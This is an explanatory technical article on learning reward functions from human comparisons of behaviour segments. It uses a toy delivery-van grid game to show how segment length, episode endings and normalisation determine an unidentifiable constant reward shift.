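# How the length and boundaries of compared behaviour shape a learned reward

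## Learning a reward from comparisons of recorded behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. Most people can tell good scrambled eggs from bad, but few could write a formula that does so from the robot's sensor readings.

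In preference-based reward learning, a person watches two recordings of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. After many such choices, an algorithm looks for a reward function (a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour) that would explain them. The agent then trains on that function instead of a hand-written one. The recordings are usually short clips, and researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Under that assumption, the learned reward depends partly on how the researchers cut the clips.

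### A van on a grid

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, built a delivery game simple enough to work through by hand. A van moves up, down, left or right across a grid, one cell at a time. Each move over plain road brings a reward of −1, and each move over brick brings −2. The game ends when the van reaches the destination, which brings +50, or runs into a sheep, which brings −50. Their map is ten cells by ten and also has coins, roadblocks and houses, but a five-by-five map with one destination, one sheep and a strip of brick is enough for most purposes.

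In the standard vocabulary, the cell where the van stands is the *state*, the four possible moves are the *actions*, and the number that comes with each move is the *reward*. A run from the first move to the end is an *episode*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The *return* is the sum of reward from a given moment to the end of the episode.

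If the van is three moves from its destination, with plain road between, driving straight there yields rewards of −1, −1 and +50, a return of 48. A five-move detour returns 46, and hitting the sheep on the second move returns −51. No policy does better than 48 from that cell, so 48 is the cell's *state value*, the return an agent can expect from there under the best policy.

Many systems also shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 50 = 38.6, and the five-move detour about 29.4. Discounting has widened the gap between them from 2 to more than 9, which is why it tends to make agents hurry. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets a discount factor of 0.9 as assuming a one-in-ten chance, at every step, that the interaction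 will end at the next one. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, while with a factor of 1 the van's returns are plain sums.

### Segments and the summed-reward model

A *segment* is a stretch of consecutive states and actions cut from an episode for comparison. Its length is its number of steps, so a segment of length three holds three actions and the four states around them. The *partial return* of a segment is the sum of reward over those steps, ignoring everything before the first step and after the last. For example, a segment that ends with a van one move short of its destination gets no credit for the van being close.

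To learn from comparisons one needs a *preference model*, a formula that takes a reward function and gives the probability that a person prefers one segment to another. The most common of these, the *summed-reward model*, uses the two partial returns and nothing else:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(sum of reward in A − sum of reward in B)

Here logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If the two sums are equal, A and B are equally likely to be chosen, and if the sums differ greatly, whichever has the larger sum is almost certain to be chosen. Many papers, including *UBP2* (2026) and *PrefMoE* (2026), write the same quantity as a fraction, with e raised to A's sum in the numerator and that term plus the matching term for B in the denominator. The formula goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 proposed a way to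 estimate scores from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

Suppose the van makes three moves over plain road in segment A, and one move over plain road and two over brick in segment B. Under the true rewards, A sums to −3 and B to −5. The difference is 2, and logistic(2) is about 0.88, so under the model people choose A 88 times in 100. Doubling every reward would double the difference and raise that rate to 98 in 100. The size of the rewards therefore also encodes how consistent people's judgements are.

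Learning runs this calculation backwards. The algorithm has the segments and the answers but not the rewards, and it searches for a reward function under which the answers are likely. Its measure of misfit is the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = − Σ [ y_A · ln P(A preferred to B) + y_B · ln P(B preferred to A) ]

The sum runs over all comparisons. If the person chose A, y_A is 1 and y_B is 0. If the person chose B, the values are reversed, and if they called it a tie, both are one half. In the example, the true rewards give a loss of 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B. The loss is high when the person's answer is unlikely under the rewards, and the fitting procedure adjusts the rewards to make such cases rare.

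The algorithm starts with a reward of 0 for both surfaces. Both segments therefore sum to 0, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 0.5, and the loss on this comparison is 0.69 whichever segment the person picks. The person picks A. Segment A contains two more plain-road moves than B, and B contains two more brick moves than A, so raising the reward for plain road and lowering it for brick reduces the loss. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 changes the reward for plain road to +0.1 and the reward for brick to −0.1. The sums are now 0.3 for A and −0.1 for B, so the predicted probability of A rises to 0.60 and the loss drops to 0.51.

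With only this one answer, the algorithm could keep widening the gap between the two sums forever, because a wider gap always makes the answer more likely. Repeated, somewhat inconsistent answers prevent this. If people choose A in 88 of 100 such comparisons, the loss is lowest when the two sums differ by about 2, which makes the learned reward for brick 1 lower than the reward for plain road, as in the true game. The learned reward for plain road may still be +0.1 when the true reward is −1, because adding the same constant to every step doesn't change the difference between the sums when the segments are equally long.

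In practice the reward function is usually a neural network that takes in a state and an action and outputs a number, rather than a list with one entry per surface. This lets what it learns from one clip carry over to situations that no person has judged.

### Where segment comparisons came from

People trained agents on human judgments for years before comparing recorded behaviour became the usual method. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts the history with TAMER, in which a person scored an agent's actions as they happened and the scores trained a reward model. In 2012 and 2014, Riad Akrour and colleagues asked for preferences between whole trajectories. In the same period, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed shorter trajectories in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, arguing that experts can assess pairs of brief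 demonstrations more easily than complete solutions. Most of their trajectories ran for ten steps. Their model did not sum rewards as the later one did, but assumed that the expert prefers whichever trajectory looks more like what a hidden target policy would have done from the same start.

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, combined short clips with the summed-reward formula and large neural networks, and applied the method to simulated robots and Atari video games. Three processes ran in parallel. The agent acted and trained on the current reward estimate, the system sent a person pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and the system refitted the reward network to all the answers so far. Clips lasted one to two seconds, or 15 to 60 steps for the robots and 25 steps for the Atari games. The person could choose the left or right clip, call a tie, or click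 "can't tell", which excluded the comparison from the data.

Christiano and colleagues instructed the contractors to pick the clip in which better things happen, and to judge only by events they saw in it. For Atari, the instructions added that how the agent had got into its situation should not matter. This comes close to asking them to compare clips by partial return. The formula did not discount rewards within a clip, which they interpret as the person not minding when in the clip things happen. They did discount rewards when training the agent, by a factor of 0.995 per step for the robots and 0.99 for the games. To allow for carelessness, they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

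Preference training of language models uses the same logistic form. Lambert describes this setting as one where a single prompt and completion form a complete episode and the reward usually applies to the whole response, without discounting. Preference training is now one stage of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### How recordings start and stop

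Cutting a segment out of an episode gives it two edges, and neither is as simple as it looks.

Two compared segments may or may not begin in the same state. If both clips show the van setting off from the same cell, they have *aligned starts*, and any difference between them comes from what the van did or from luck along the way. Wilson and colleagues always compared segments with aligned starts, which they could do because their simulator could start from any state. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the system to an arbitrary state, so their segments generally began in different states, which they acknowledged makes a comparison harder to interpret. One clip might show the van near its destination and the other might show it at the far side of the map only because the clips started in different places.

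A recording can end by termination or truncation. *Termination* means that the task is over, by success or failure, as when the van arrives or hits the sheep. *Truncation* means that the recording or episode stops while the task could have gone on, as when the operator halts every run after 100 moves. A clip that ends mid-journey is also truncated. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, illustrates the difference with a motor race. If crossing the line after the last lap terminates the episode, a car loses nothing by crashing just beyond it. If the episode is only truncated there, the agent should drive as though the race continued, and so more cautiously.

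Segments of equal length are harder to obtain when an episode can end partway through one. For example, the van might arrive on the second step of a three-step segment. One way to supply the missing step is to add an *absorbing state*, a notional state that the agent enters after termination and never leaves, collecting a reward of 0 at each step. The segment's rewards are then −1, +50 and 0. The alternative is to discard any segment that runs past the end of its episode, or never to record one.

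This matters most in a *variable-horizon task*, where episodes from the same state can last different numbers of steps. The delivery game is one, since from the same cell the van may finish in three moves, or in five, or keep driving. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, gives two standard test problems as examples. A long episode is a bad sign in MountainCar, where the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, but a good sign in CartPole, where it ends when a balanced pole falls over. The delivery game would have a fixed horizon if it always ran for exactly 100 steps, with the van parked after arrival. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments.

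### What can vary, and what a judgement can mean

A designer of comparisons must therefore decide how long the segments are, whether they start from the same state, and how the data represent endings and cut-offs. A segment can be anything from a single step to a whole episode. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that chatbot training usually treats an entire response as one action, so each segment is one step long. That step is also the whole episode when the conversation is a single question and answer, but not when the conversation has more turns.

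The length and boundaries of a segment affect what a preference can reveal, and so does the rule people use to judge it. They may add up the rewards they see in the segment, as the summed-reward model assumes, or they may judge by *regret*, which is how much expected return the segment's decisions lose compared with the best decisions available. A researcher can also show people whole episodes, so that they see everything that matters, including the ending. But each preference then covers what may be hundreds of steps, and the algorithm has to work out which of them led to the preference, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

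## Why segments of equal length cannot show what a time step is worth

In the fitting example above, one step of gradient descent gave plain road a reward of +0.1, although the true reward for a move over plain road is −1. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct the sign, because comparisons of equally long segments can show only how much better one step is than another. An agent that can choose when to finish also needs to know whether an ordinary step is worth taking at all.

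### The constant cancels

Take any reward function and add the same number c to the reward of every step. This is a *constant shift*. A segment of length L has L steps, so the shift adds cL to its partial return. If segments A and B both have length L, then

(sum in A + cL) − (sum in B + cL) = sum in A − sum in B

The summed-reward model depends only on this difference, so every predicted preference stays the same. With c = 10, the sums of −3 and −5 in the earlier example become 27 and 25. They still differ by 2, so the model still predicts that people choose A 88 times in 100.

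The cross-entropy loss is therefore the same for the original and shifted rewards, regardless of what people answer or how many answers there are. Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited comparisons generated by it are enough to recover the optimal policies. They prove that the summed-reward model is not identifiable in tasks where episodes can vary in length. Inconsistent answers don't help either. The algorithm can infer the gap between the two sums from how often people choose A, but adding the same amount to both sums leaves that gap unchanged.

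Discounting inside the segment makes no difference. With a discount factor γ below 1, the shift adds c to the first step, γc to the second, γ²c to the third and so on, which comes to

c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(L−1)) = c(1 − γ^L) / (1 − γ)

This amount depends on c, γ and L, which are the same for both segments, so it cancels too. With γ = 0.9 and three steps, each sum rises by 2.71c. Knox and colleagues point out that people do not usually discount exponentially, and that a popular alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which the weights fall off along a different curve. The added amount still cancels under hyperbolic discounting, or with any other weights that depend only on a step's position in the segment.

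### When the constant changes what the agent does

In fixed-horizon tasks, every episode from a given state lasts T steps, so adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds cT to every return and does not change the ranking of policies. Something similar holds in continuing tasks, which never end. In the fixed-horizon version of the delivery game, the shift would not change the ranking if the learned reward function also scored the moves the van spends parked.

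In the ordinary delivery game, however, the number of moves can vary. From three moves away, driving straight to the destination earns 48, as before. Circling on plain road until the operator stops the run after 20 moves earns −20. Adding c to the reward for every move changes these totals to 48 + 3c and −20 + 20c, which are equal when 17c = 68, or c = 4.

| c | Reward for a plain-road move | Direct route, 3 moves | Circling, 20 moves |
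|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 48 | −20 |
| 2 | +1 | 54 | 20 |
| 4 | +3 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | +4 | 63 | 80 |

The direct route stops being the best plan well before c reaches 4. Once c passes 1, each move over plain road earns a positive reward, so a van that can keep track of the deadline earns more by circling first and arriving late. With c = 2, arriving on the nineteenth move returns 70, compared with 54 for driving straight there. If there is no deadline, any c above 1 lets the van collect unlimited reward by never arriving.

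Knox and colleagues (2023) give a general rule for undiscounted tasks without randomness, based on the total reward along each loop, meaning a route that starts and ends in the same state. The optimal policy never finishes if any loop has a positive total, and it does finish if every loop has a negative total. On the delivery map, a coin is worth +1 and stays in place after the van drives over it, so going back and forth between a coin and an empty stretch of plain road loses only 1 every two moves. Adding just over 0.5 to the reward for each move would make that loop's total positive.

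Discounting during training raises the threshold but does not remove it. Endless circling on plain road beats the direct route once c exceeds about 6.7 with a discount factor of 0.9, or about 1.5 with a factor of 0.99, which is closer to common practice.

A negative shift has the opposite effect. If the agent in CartPole, the pole-balancing task, earns +1 for every step that the pole stays up, keeping it up for 200 steps returns 200 and dropping it after 10 returns 10. Subtracting 2 from every step changes these returns to −200 and −10, so the best policy is to drop the pole as fast as possible. A negative shift can also cause failure in a task that is meant to end. Suppose the van is twelve moves from its destination and two moves from a sheep. Under the true rewards, it should drive to its destination, which returns 39, rather than hit the sheep, which returns −51. If the learned reward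 is more than 9 too low at every step, hitting the sheep gives the higher return because it ends the episode ten moves sooner.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from people, includes a pair that isolates the problem. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep going in the first and stop at once in the second. The two reward functions differ by a constant shift of 2. Under the summed-reward model, any two equally long segments tie in both tasks, so the tasks produce the same preference data even though their optimal behaviours are opposite.

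Freire and colleagues used the pair to test three implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that imitates demonstrations by rewarding behaviour that a classifier cannot tell apart from the demonstrator's. Two implementations matched the expert when steps earned +1 and did worse than random behaviour when steps earned −1. The third succeeded when steps earned −1 and failed when they earned +1. They explain that such failures usually occur because many implementations wrongly give terminal states a value of zero, so the sign of the learned reward elsewhere determines whether the agent ends the episode sooner or later. The results show that the sign of the reward for an ordinary step can decide the outcome, and that two versions of the same algorithm can get opposite signs. They don't bear on what comparisons can reveal, because these programs learned from demonstrations.

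More than one reward function can fit the same data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general treatment of this ambiguity, which is harmless for choosing a policy if all the functions that fit have the same optimal policies. One transformation that always preserves optimal policies is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Φ has to be 0 in terminal states.

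Potential shaping explains why adding a constant c to every step's reward is safe in a task that never ends and unsafe in one that does. In a discounted task without terminal states, setting Φ to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere adds c to each step, so the constant shift is a case of potential shaping and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the task can end, Φ drops to 0 at the terminal state, and the same shaping adds c/(1 − γ) to the last step instead of c. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every earlier step would be harmless if the last step gained 10, to make up for the extra reward the agent gives up by finishing, but a constant shift adds only 1 there.

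### What clips of different lengths would add

Suppose segment A has L_A steps and segment B has L_B steps. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the difference between their summed rewards by c(L_A − L_B). This change is zero when the segments have equal length, so people's answers carry information about c only when the lengths differ.

Suppose segment A is three moves over plain road and segment B is five. The true sums are −3 and −5, so the model predicts that people choose A 88% of the time. If the learned rewards are 1 too high per step, both sums are 0 and the prediction is 50%. If they are 2 too high, the sums are 3 and 5 and the prediction is 12%. Only c = 0 fits people's choices. Once equal-length comparisons have determined the differences in reward between kinds of step, a single pair of unequal length, shown to enough people, would determine c.

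Discounting within the clips weakens this signal. The difference then changes by c(γ^(L_B) − γ^(L_A)) / (1 − γ). For clips of 60 and 50 steps, that is about 0.03c with a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 10c without discounting. The discounted change is small because the weights are close to zero by the fiftieth step.

The people judging would also have to count time in the way the formula does. Someone who adds up the penalty for each move will prefer three moves over plain road to five. Someone who judges how well the van is driving may see no difference and call it a tie, and the algorithm will then assign a reward of 0 to a move over plain road. The true reward is −1, so this is a shift of exactly 1, the point at which circling is no longer penalized. A comparison of unequal clips can therefore supply the missing constant, but the constant is only as reliable as the assumption that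 people penalize the extra steps.

Most datasets of short clips use clips of equal length. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method in which the agent explores on its own before receiving comparisons, used 50-step segments for simulated walking robots and 10-step segments for robot-arm tasks. Whole episodes, by contrast, often differ in length.

A constant shift in reward usually cancels for language models too, because each response usually counts as a single step, even though two responses to the same prompt rarely contain the same number of words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that reward models tend to score longer responses higher regardless of quality, and lists dividing the reward by the response's length as one remedy. Unlike a constant shift, this bias is a pattern the reward model has learned about responses, and comparisons can reveal it.

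### What sets the constant when the comparisons do not

The agent has to train on specific reward values, so c always has some value. Unless someone sets it deliberately, it depends on where the fitting procedure starts. In the fitting example, the average of the two surfaces' rewards started at 0 and would have stayed there however long the fitting ran, because with segments of equal length, gradient descent subtracts from the other entries whatever it adds to one. When the gap between the surfaces reaches its true size of 1, plain road has a reward of +0.5 and brick −0.5. The shift is then 1.5, which is enough for the agent to gain reward by circling endlessly. In a neural network that adds a bias term to its output, the gradient of the preference loss with respect to that term is exactly zero, so the loss never moves it from its initial value.

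Researchers usually do more than this, though often for other reasons. Knox and colleagues (2022) list three techniques that remove the ambiguity in earlier work: normalising the rewards, passing them through a tanh function, and L2 regularisation.

Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. They called this a typical preprocessing step that was particularly appropriate here because the comparisons leave the position of the rewards "underdetermined". An agent collects no reward after an episode ends, so setting the mean to zero amounts to assuming that the average step is worth the same as being finished.

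How reasonable that is depends on the steps that go into the average. Suppose they come from the agent's recent behaviour, and the van has made 60 moves over plain road and 40 over brick without finding its destination. The average reward is −1.4. Normalising adds 1.4 to every reward, so a plain-road move now gets +0.4 before rescaling, which gives the van a reason to keep driving. Later, when the van has learned to drive straight to a destination three moves away, the average is +16 and the same plain-road move gets −17. The reward for that move has gone from slightly positive to steeply negative because the agent has improved, even though the task is the same. Whenever the steps in a batch have different rewards, centring makes the above-average ones positive, and an agent that can repeat those steps in a loop may never finish the task.

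These problems did not affect Christiano and colleagues' work because they had removed variable-length episodes, though their stated reason was that the conditions for ending an episode leak information about the task, as when a run stops because a robot has fallen over. Knox and colleagues suspect that tasks are commonly forced to a fixed length partly because the summed-reward model performs poorly otherwise.

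Normalising is now a standard option for language models too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends subtracting the average score of the model's responses to a prompt, which it says stabilises training. It also describes a setting in TRL, a software library for training language models, that penalises reward models whose average output is not zero. When each response is a one-step episode, adding a constant to every reward cannot affect which response is best. It could matter if a model were trained on the total reward of a conversation and could influence the number of turns.

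The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Lee and colleagues applied it to the output of their reward networks, giving stability in reward learning as the reason. This limits the constant that can be added to every step's reward, but doesn't fully fix it. If the best and worst steps differ by 2, their rewards must sit at the two ends of the range. If they differ by 0.5, the whole set of rewards can still slide up or down within a range of 1.5. Using tanh this way assumes that the best and worst conceivable steps are about equally far from zero, the value of being finished.

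A bounded output also makes errors in the constant more serious because it limits the reward for reaching a goal. In the delivery game, the destination's +50 becomes at most +1. If plain road ends up at +0.3, the direct route returns at most 1.6, while six moves of circling return 1.8. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, plotted the true rewards alongside those PEBBLE learned with a tanh output. The scale differed, but the learned rewards were "reasonably well-aligned" with the true ones. Two curves can rise and fall together whatever constant separates them, so this agreement is evidence for the learned differences between steps but not for the learned constant.

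In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) use L2 regularisation, which here adds a penalty on the squared rewards to the loss. Their method learns a Q-function, which gives the expected return after taking a given action in a given state, and derives the rewards from it rather than from a separate reward network. They note that adding a constant to every reward does not affect the preference probabilities but changes the Q-function. In a continuing task with a discount factor of 0.99, for example, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 100 to every Q-value. Many reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy by repeatedly raising its Q-values, so without a penalty the implied rewards could keep drifting upward and the Q-values might never converge. The penalty makes the solution unique and helps centre the rewards near zero.

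The preference loss does not change with the constant c, so the penalty alone determines its value. The sum of (r + c)² over a set of steps is smallest when c is minus the average of r, so the average reward over the penalised steps becomes zero, however weak the penalty is. This is the same assumption as in zero-mean normalisation, but the penalty also shrinks the differences in reward between steps. Christiano and colleagues also used L2 regularisation, to limit overfitting, and normalised the rewards afterwards. L2 regularisation usually penalises the network's weights, which pulls the reward of unfamiliar steps towards whatever the network outputs when its weights are small, typically about 0.

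Knox and colleagues note that the papers using these devices do not discuss their assumptions about people's interests. The criticism seems fair, although Christiano and colleagues do say that the comparisons leave the position of the rewards undetermined, and Hejna and Sadigh explain what goes wrong in training if nothing fixes it. Both groups are concerned with getting the algorithm to run well, and neither asks whether zero is the right value for an average step. Zero is too high for a task that should end as soon as possible and too low for one that should go on as long as possible.

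### Where the argument stops holding

The derivation holds only if the two clips are exactly equal in length. If one has 60 steps and the other 59, perhaps because the recorder dropped a frame, adding c to every step's reward changes the difference between their totals by c. Viewers wouldn't notice the missing frame, but the algorithm would treat their answers as evidence about the constant. If people are indifferent to the extra frame, the best fit gives the average step a reward of about 0. A few accidental mismatches would therefore introduce the same assumption as normalisation.

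When clips are equally long, a constant shift has no effect on any formula that depends only on the difference between the two sums, whether or not it uses the logistic curve. The same is true of the version in which Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random. If averages replace sums, a shift of c adds c to both averages whatever the lengths, so even clips of unequal length carry no information about it. A shift can affect a formula that gives some steps more weight because of what happens in them, since the weights in A and B need not add up to the same total. It can also affect preferences based on regret, because it can change which actions are optimal.

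The last premise is that the reward model can represent the shift. A large neural network generally can. A simpler model may not, in which case its designer has fixed the constant by choosing that model, perhaps without noticing. Knox and colleagues learned rewards for the delivery game as a weighted sum of six features. In such a model, a shift is possible only if some weighted sum of the features equals 1 on every step. For example, a simplified game might have four features, which mark a move over plain road, a move over brick, an arrival and a collision with a sheep. Every move has exactly one of these features, so adding c to all four weights shifts every reward by c.

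Suppose the designer treats plain road as the default and leaves out its feature, which fixes its value at 0. Equal-length comparisons can then determine the other values: −1 for brick, +51 for the destination and −49 for the sheep. The differences between these values are all correct, but every route to the destination over plain road now returns 51 regardless of length, so the reward no longer favours shorter routes. To recover the original game, the designer would have to set plain road to −1, and comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine that number.

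## How episode endings and cut-offs enter the comparison

Comparisons of equally long clips don't determine how much an ordinary step is worth relative to being finished, but episode endings can. If the van arrives on the second step of a three-step segment, the segment holds only two moves, so comparing it with a segment of three moves gives some information about what a move is worth. This works only if the data mark the arrival as an ending, and recordings also stop for other reasons.

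### Three ways for a recording to stop

| What happened | Example | Reward still to come under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| The task terminated | The van arrived, or hit a sheep | 0 |
| A time limit truncated the episode | The operator halted the run after 100 moves, with the van two moves from its destination | 49, but the run stopped before the van could earn it |
| The clip ended | The van was in the same cell at the clip's last frame and then drove on | 49, and the log holds the rest of the run |

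*rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast routines for reinforcement learning, distinguishes between terminations, truncations and the edge of the recorded window. After a termination, its routines set the value of what follows to zero. After a truncation, they use a continuation value that the user supplies, because the next entry in the data belongs to a different episode. They do not treat the edge of the recorded window as the end of an episode.

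Older logs often don't clearly separate termination from truncation. According to *Handling Time Limits*, a page of Gymnasium's documentation, versions of OpenAI Gym before 0.26 sent a single "done" signal for both and noted truncation only in a separate field. Which endings count as terminations is partly the designer's decision. The page lists a robot falling down as a termination and a robot going out of bounds as a truncation. A time limit that belongs to the task, such as a delivery deadline, counts as a termination, and the agent needs to observe how much time remains.

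A recording that stops early also hides whatever would have happened next. A clip cut one move before the van hits a sheep can look just like a clip of safe driving. Statisticians call it *right censoring* when observation stops before the event of interest. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) trains agents using only the signal that they have failed. It treats runs that reach the time limit without a failure as having survived, and leaves a correction for censoring to future work.

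The summed-reward model counts only the rewards within a segment, so a truncated episode needs no special treatment as long as the segment has its full number of steps. A shorter segment can distort the learned reward. For example, if the operator's limit leaves a final segment of two moves over plain road and the software fills the missing third step with a reward of 0, the sum is −2, compared with −3 for three moves over plain road. People who have no preference between the two clips will call them a tie, and the algorithm will learn a reward of 0 for a move instead of −1, although no task has ended. It is safer to discard such a segment, as well as any segment that runs across a reset, where the van jumps from one episode's last cell to the next episode's first.

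### Padding a segment that ends early

The missing steps can be useful when the task really has terminated. Suppose the van makes two moves over plain road and arrives on the third. The rewards are −1, −1 and +50, which sum to 48. With the first move removed, the van arrives on the second step. The algorithm fills the third step with the absorbing state, whose reward it fixes at zero, so the rewards are −1, +50 and 0, which sum to 49. Removing both plain-road moves gives +50, 0 and 0, which sum to 50.

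Now add a constant c to the reward of every real step but leave the padding at zero. The three sums become 48 + 3c, 49 + 2c and 50 + c. The first segment gains more than the others because it has more real steps, so c no longer cancels. The summed-reward model predicts how often people prefer each padded segment to the original:

| c | Reward for a plain-road move | Prefer the segment with one padding step | Prefer the segment with two padding steps |
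|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | +1 | 27% | 12% |

If people choose the padded segments 73% and 88% of the time, only c = 0 fits.

Knox and colleagues built pairs of this kind for their delivery game. They took each segment that ended in a terminal state and made two more from it by removing one or two steps from the front and adding the same number of absorbing-state steps at the end. They then paired each new segment with the original. Both segments in a pair include the arrival, so the +50 cancels. If only one segment included the arrival and the other showed three ordinary moves, the sums would differ by about 50. The model would then predict a preference of almost 100% whether c was 0 or 2, so people's answers would provide very little information about c.

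The method fails if the rewards for the padding steps can shift too. Suppose the reward network also produces an output for the absorbing state, and that output isn't fixed at zero. Adding c to every output raises all three sums by 3c, so the differences stay at 1 and 2 and the predictions at 73% and 88% for every c. But the agent still collects nothing after it finishes, so c affects what it does. To keep the zero point fixed, the software has to either overwrite the network's output with zero after an ending or subtract the absorbing state's output from the reward of every step. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, setting every feature to zero in the absorbing state has the same effect.

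Later processing can also undo the anchor. If the designer fits the rewards with padding and then subtracts their mean, a normalisation Christiano and colleagues also used, the reward for every real step shifts while the reward after termination stays at zero. Dividing all the rewards by a positive number avoids this problem because it leaves zero unchanged.

### What time after the ending is worth

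Fixing the padding at zero adds the assumption that time after termination is worth nothing to people. Knox and colleagues call their method imperfect for this reason, noting that finishing may free the agent for other tasks with positive reward.

Suppose people think that a van earns 2 per step on other jobs after delivering its parcel. They then value the segment with one padding step at 51 rather than 49, which is 3 more than the original. The algorithm can fit this gap only by learning a reward of −3 for each move on plain road. This reward leads to the behaviour these people want, although it differs from the one in the delivery game. A van that could be earning 2 per step elsewhere ought to hurry, even over brick if that saves enough moves.

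The assumption does more harm when different endings are followed by different things. Suppose the van is free for other jobs after an arrival but spends the same time in a garage after hitting a sheep. Pairs that end in arrivals and pairs that end in collisions then imply different constants. A single padding value cannot fit both, so the fitted constant will depend on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains.

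People may also ignore the padding, which shows nothing happening, and judge only how well the van drives. As with clips of unequal length, the resulting ties would set the reward for plain road to 0. The people in Knox and colleagues' study had reason to consider the padding too, because their instructions gave the rewards in dollars and described each move as using up gas.

### What happens without the padded pairs

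Knox and colleagues first collected answers about segments in which the episode either continued throughout or ended on the last step, so both segments in a pair had the same number of real moves. A reward learned from these answers with the summed-reward model gave the van a normalised return of −12.7, on a scale where 0 is the score of random driving and 1 is optimal. A reward learned from the same answers with the regret model, which assumes that people judge by regret, gave 0.999.

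The researchers then collected more answers specifically to help the summed-reward model. The new pairs were either padded pairs or pairs in which only one segment reached a terminal state. With all 1,812 answers, both models led to near-optimal driving. When the researchers removed only the padded pairs, the scores went back to −12.7 and 0.999, so the missing padding was enough to cause the failure even with the other new pairs still in the data.

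A score of −12.7 is too low to come from collisions. With a destination worth 50 on a map ten cells across, the best return can only be a few tens of points, so the learned policy must have returned hundreds of points less than random driving. Hitting a sheep subtracts only 50. The van probably never stopped. Knox and colleagues scored policies with a discount factor of 0.999 so that a van which drives forever would not have a return of minus infinity. At that factor, endless driving over plain road loses 1,000 points. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which uses the same game, also notes that a policy from a poorly learned reward can avoid terminal states endlessly. The exact size of the −12.7 therefore depends on the discount factor, and a factor of 0.99 would have made the failure look much milder.

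These results came from a single map, and each score from one fit to the whole set of answers. Knox and colleagues also ran a broader test on 100 random maps, where each preference model learned from answers it had generated itself, so every answer fitted its assumptions. The summed-reward model did worse without segments that ended early, while the regret model did about equally well with and without them. The researchers chose a learning rate separately for each combination of model and dataset, so an unsuitable learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

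The summed-reward model did well when the data included segments that ended early. In the main experiment, which used mostly the same maps, it came close to optimal on 91 of 100 maps after 3,000 comparisons, compared with 96 for the regret model. Padding therefore removes most of the problem when the answers follow summed reward and time after termination is worth zero. The human results suggest that padding can also work with people's answers, at least when the researchers have taught them the penalty for each move.

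### Making every episode the same length

The more common remedy is to remove endings from the task. In the simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, an episode normally stops when certain measurements leave a set range, for example when the robot falls over. They let the episode continue and added a penalty for being outside the range, and the agent had to learn about this penalty from comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so it saw one continuous episode even though the game still restarted. When a program supplied the judgements instead of a person, it applied a penalty in place of the game's ending, except in Pong.

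Episode endings can leak information about the task. If falling ends the episode, for example, any constant positive reward per step teaches a walking robot to stay upright. An experiment could then seem to show that the agent had learned from people's preferences when it had learned from the endings.

The imitation library's documentation makes the same point in a warning headed "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". An algorithm can solve MountainCar and CartPole by learning only the sign of the reward, which is negative in MountainCar and positive in CartPole. Success on these tasks is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm could learn a more complicated reward. By default, the library stops with an error if a user runs its preference-comparison method, or either of two methods that learn rewards from demonstrations, on a variable-horizon task. Users can override the check,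 and the documentation lists some acceptable reasons, such as studying the bias itself. Another is that the ending reveals little of what the agent must learn, as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode stops if the robot falls over. Even then, the documentation recommends disclosing the information leak prominently.

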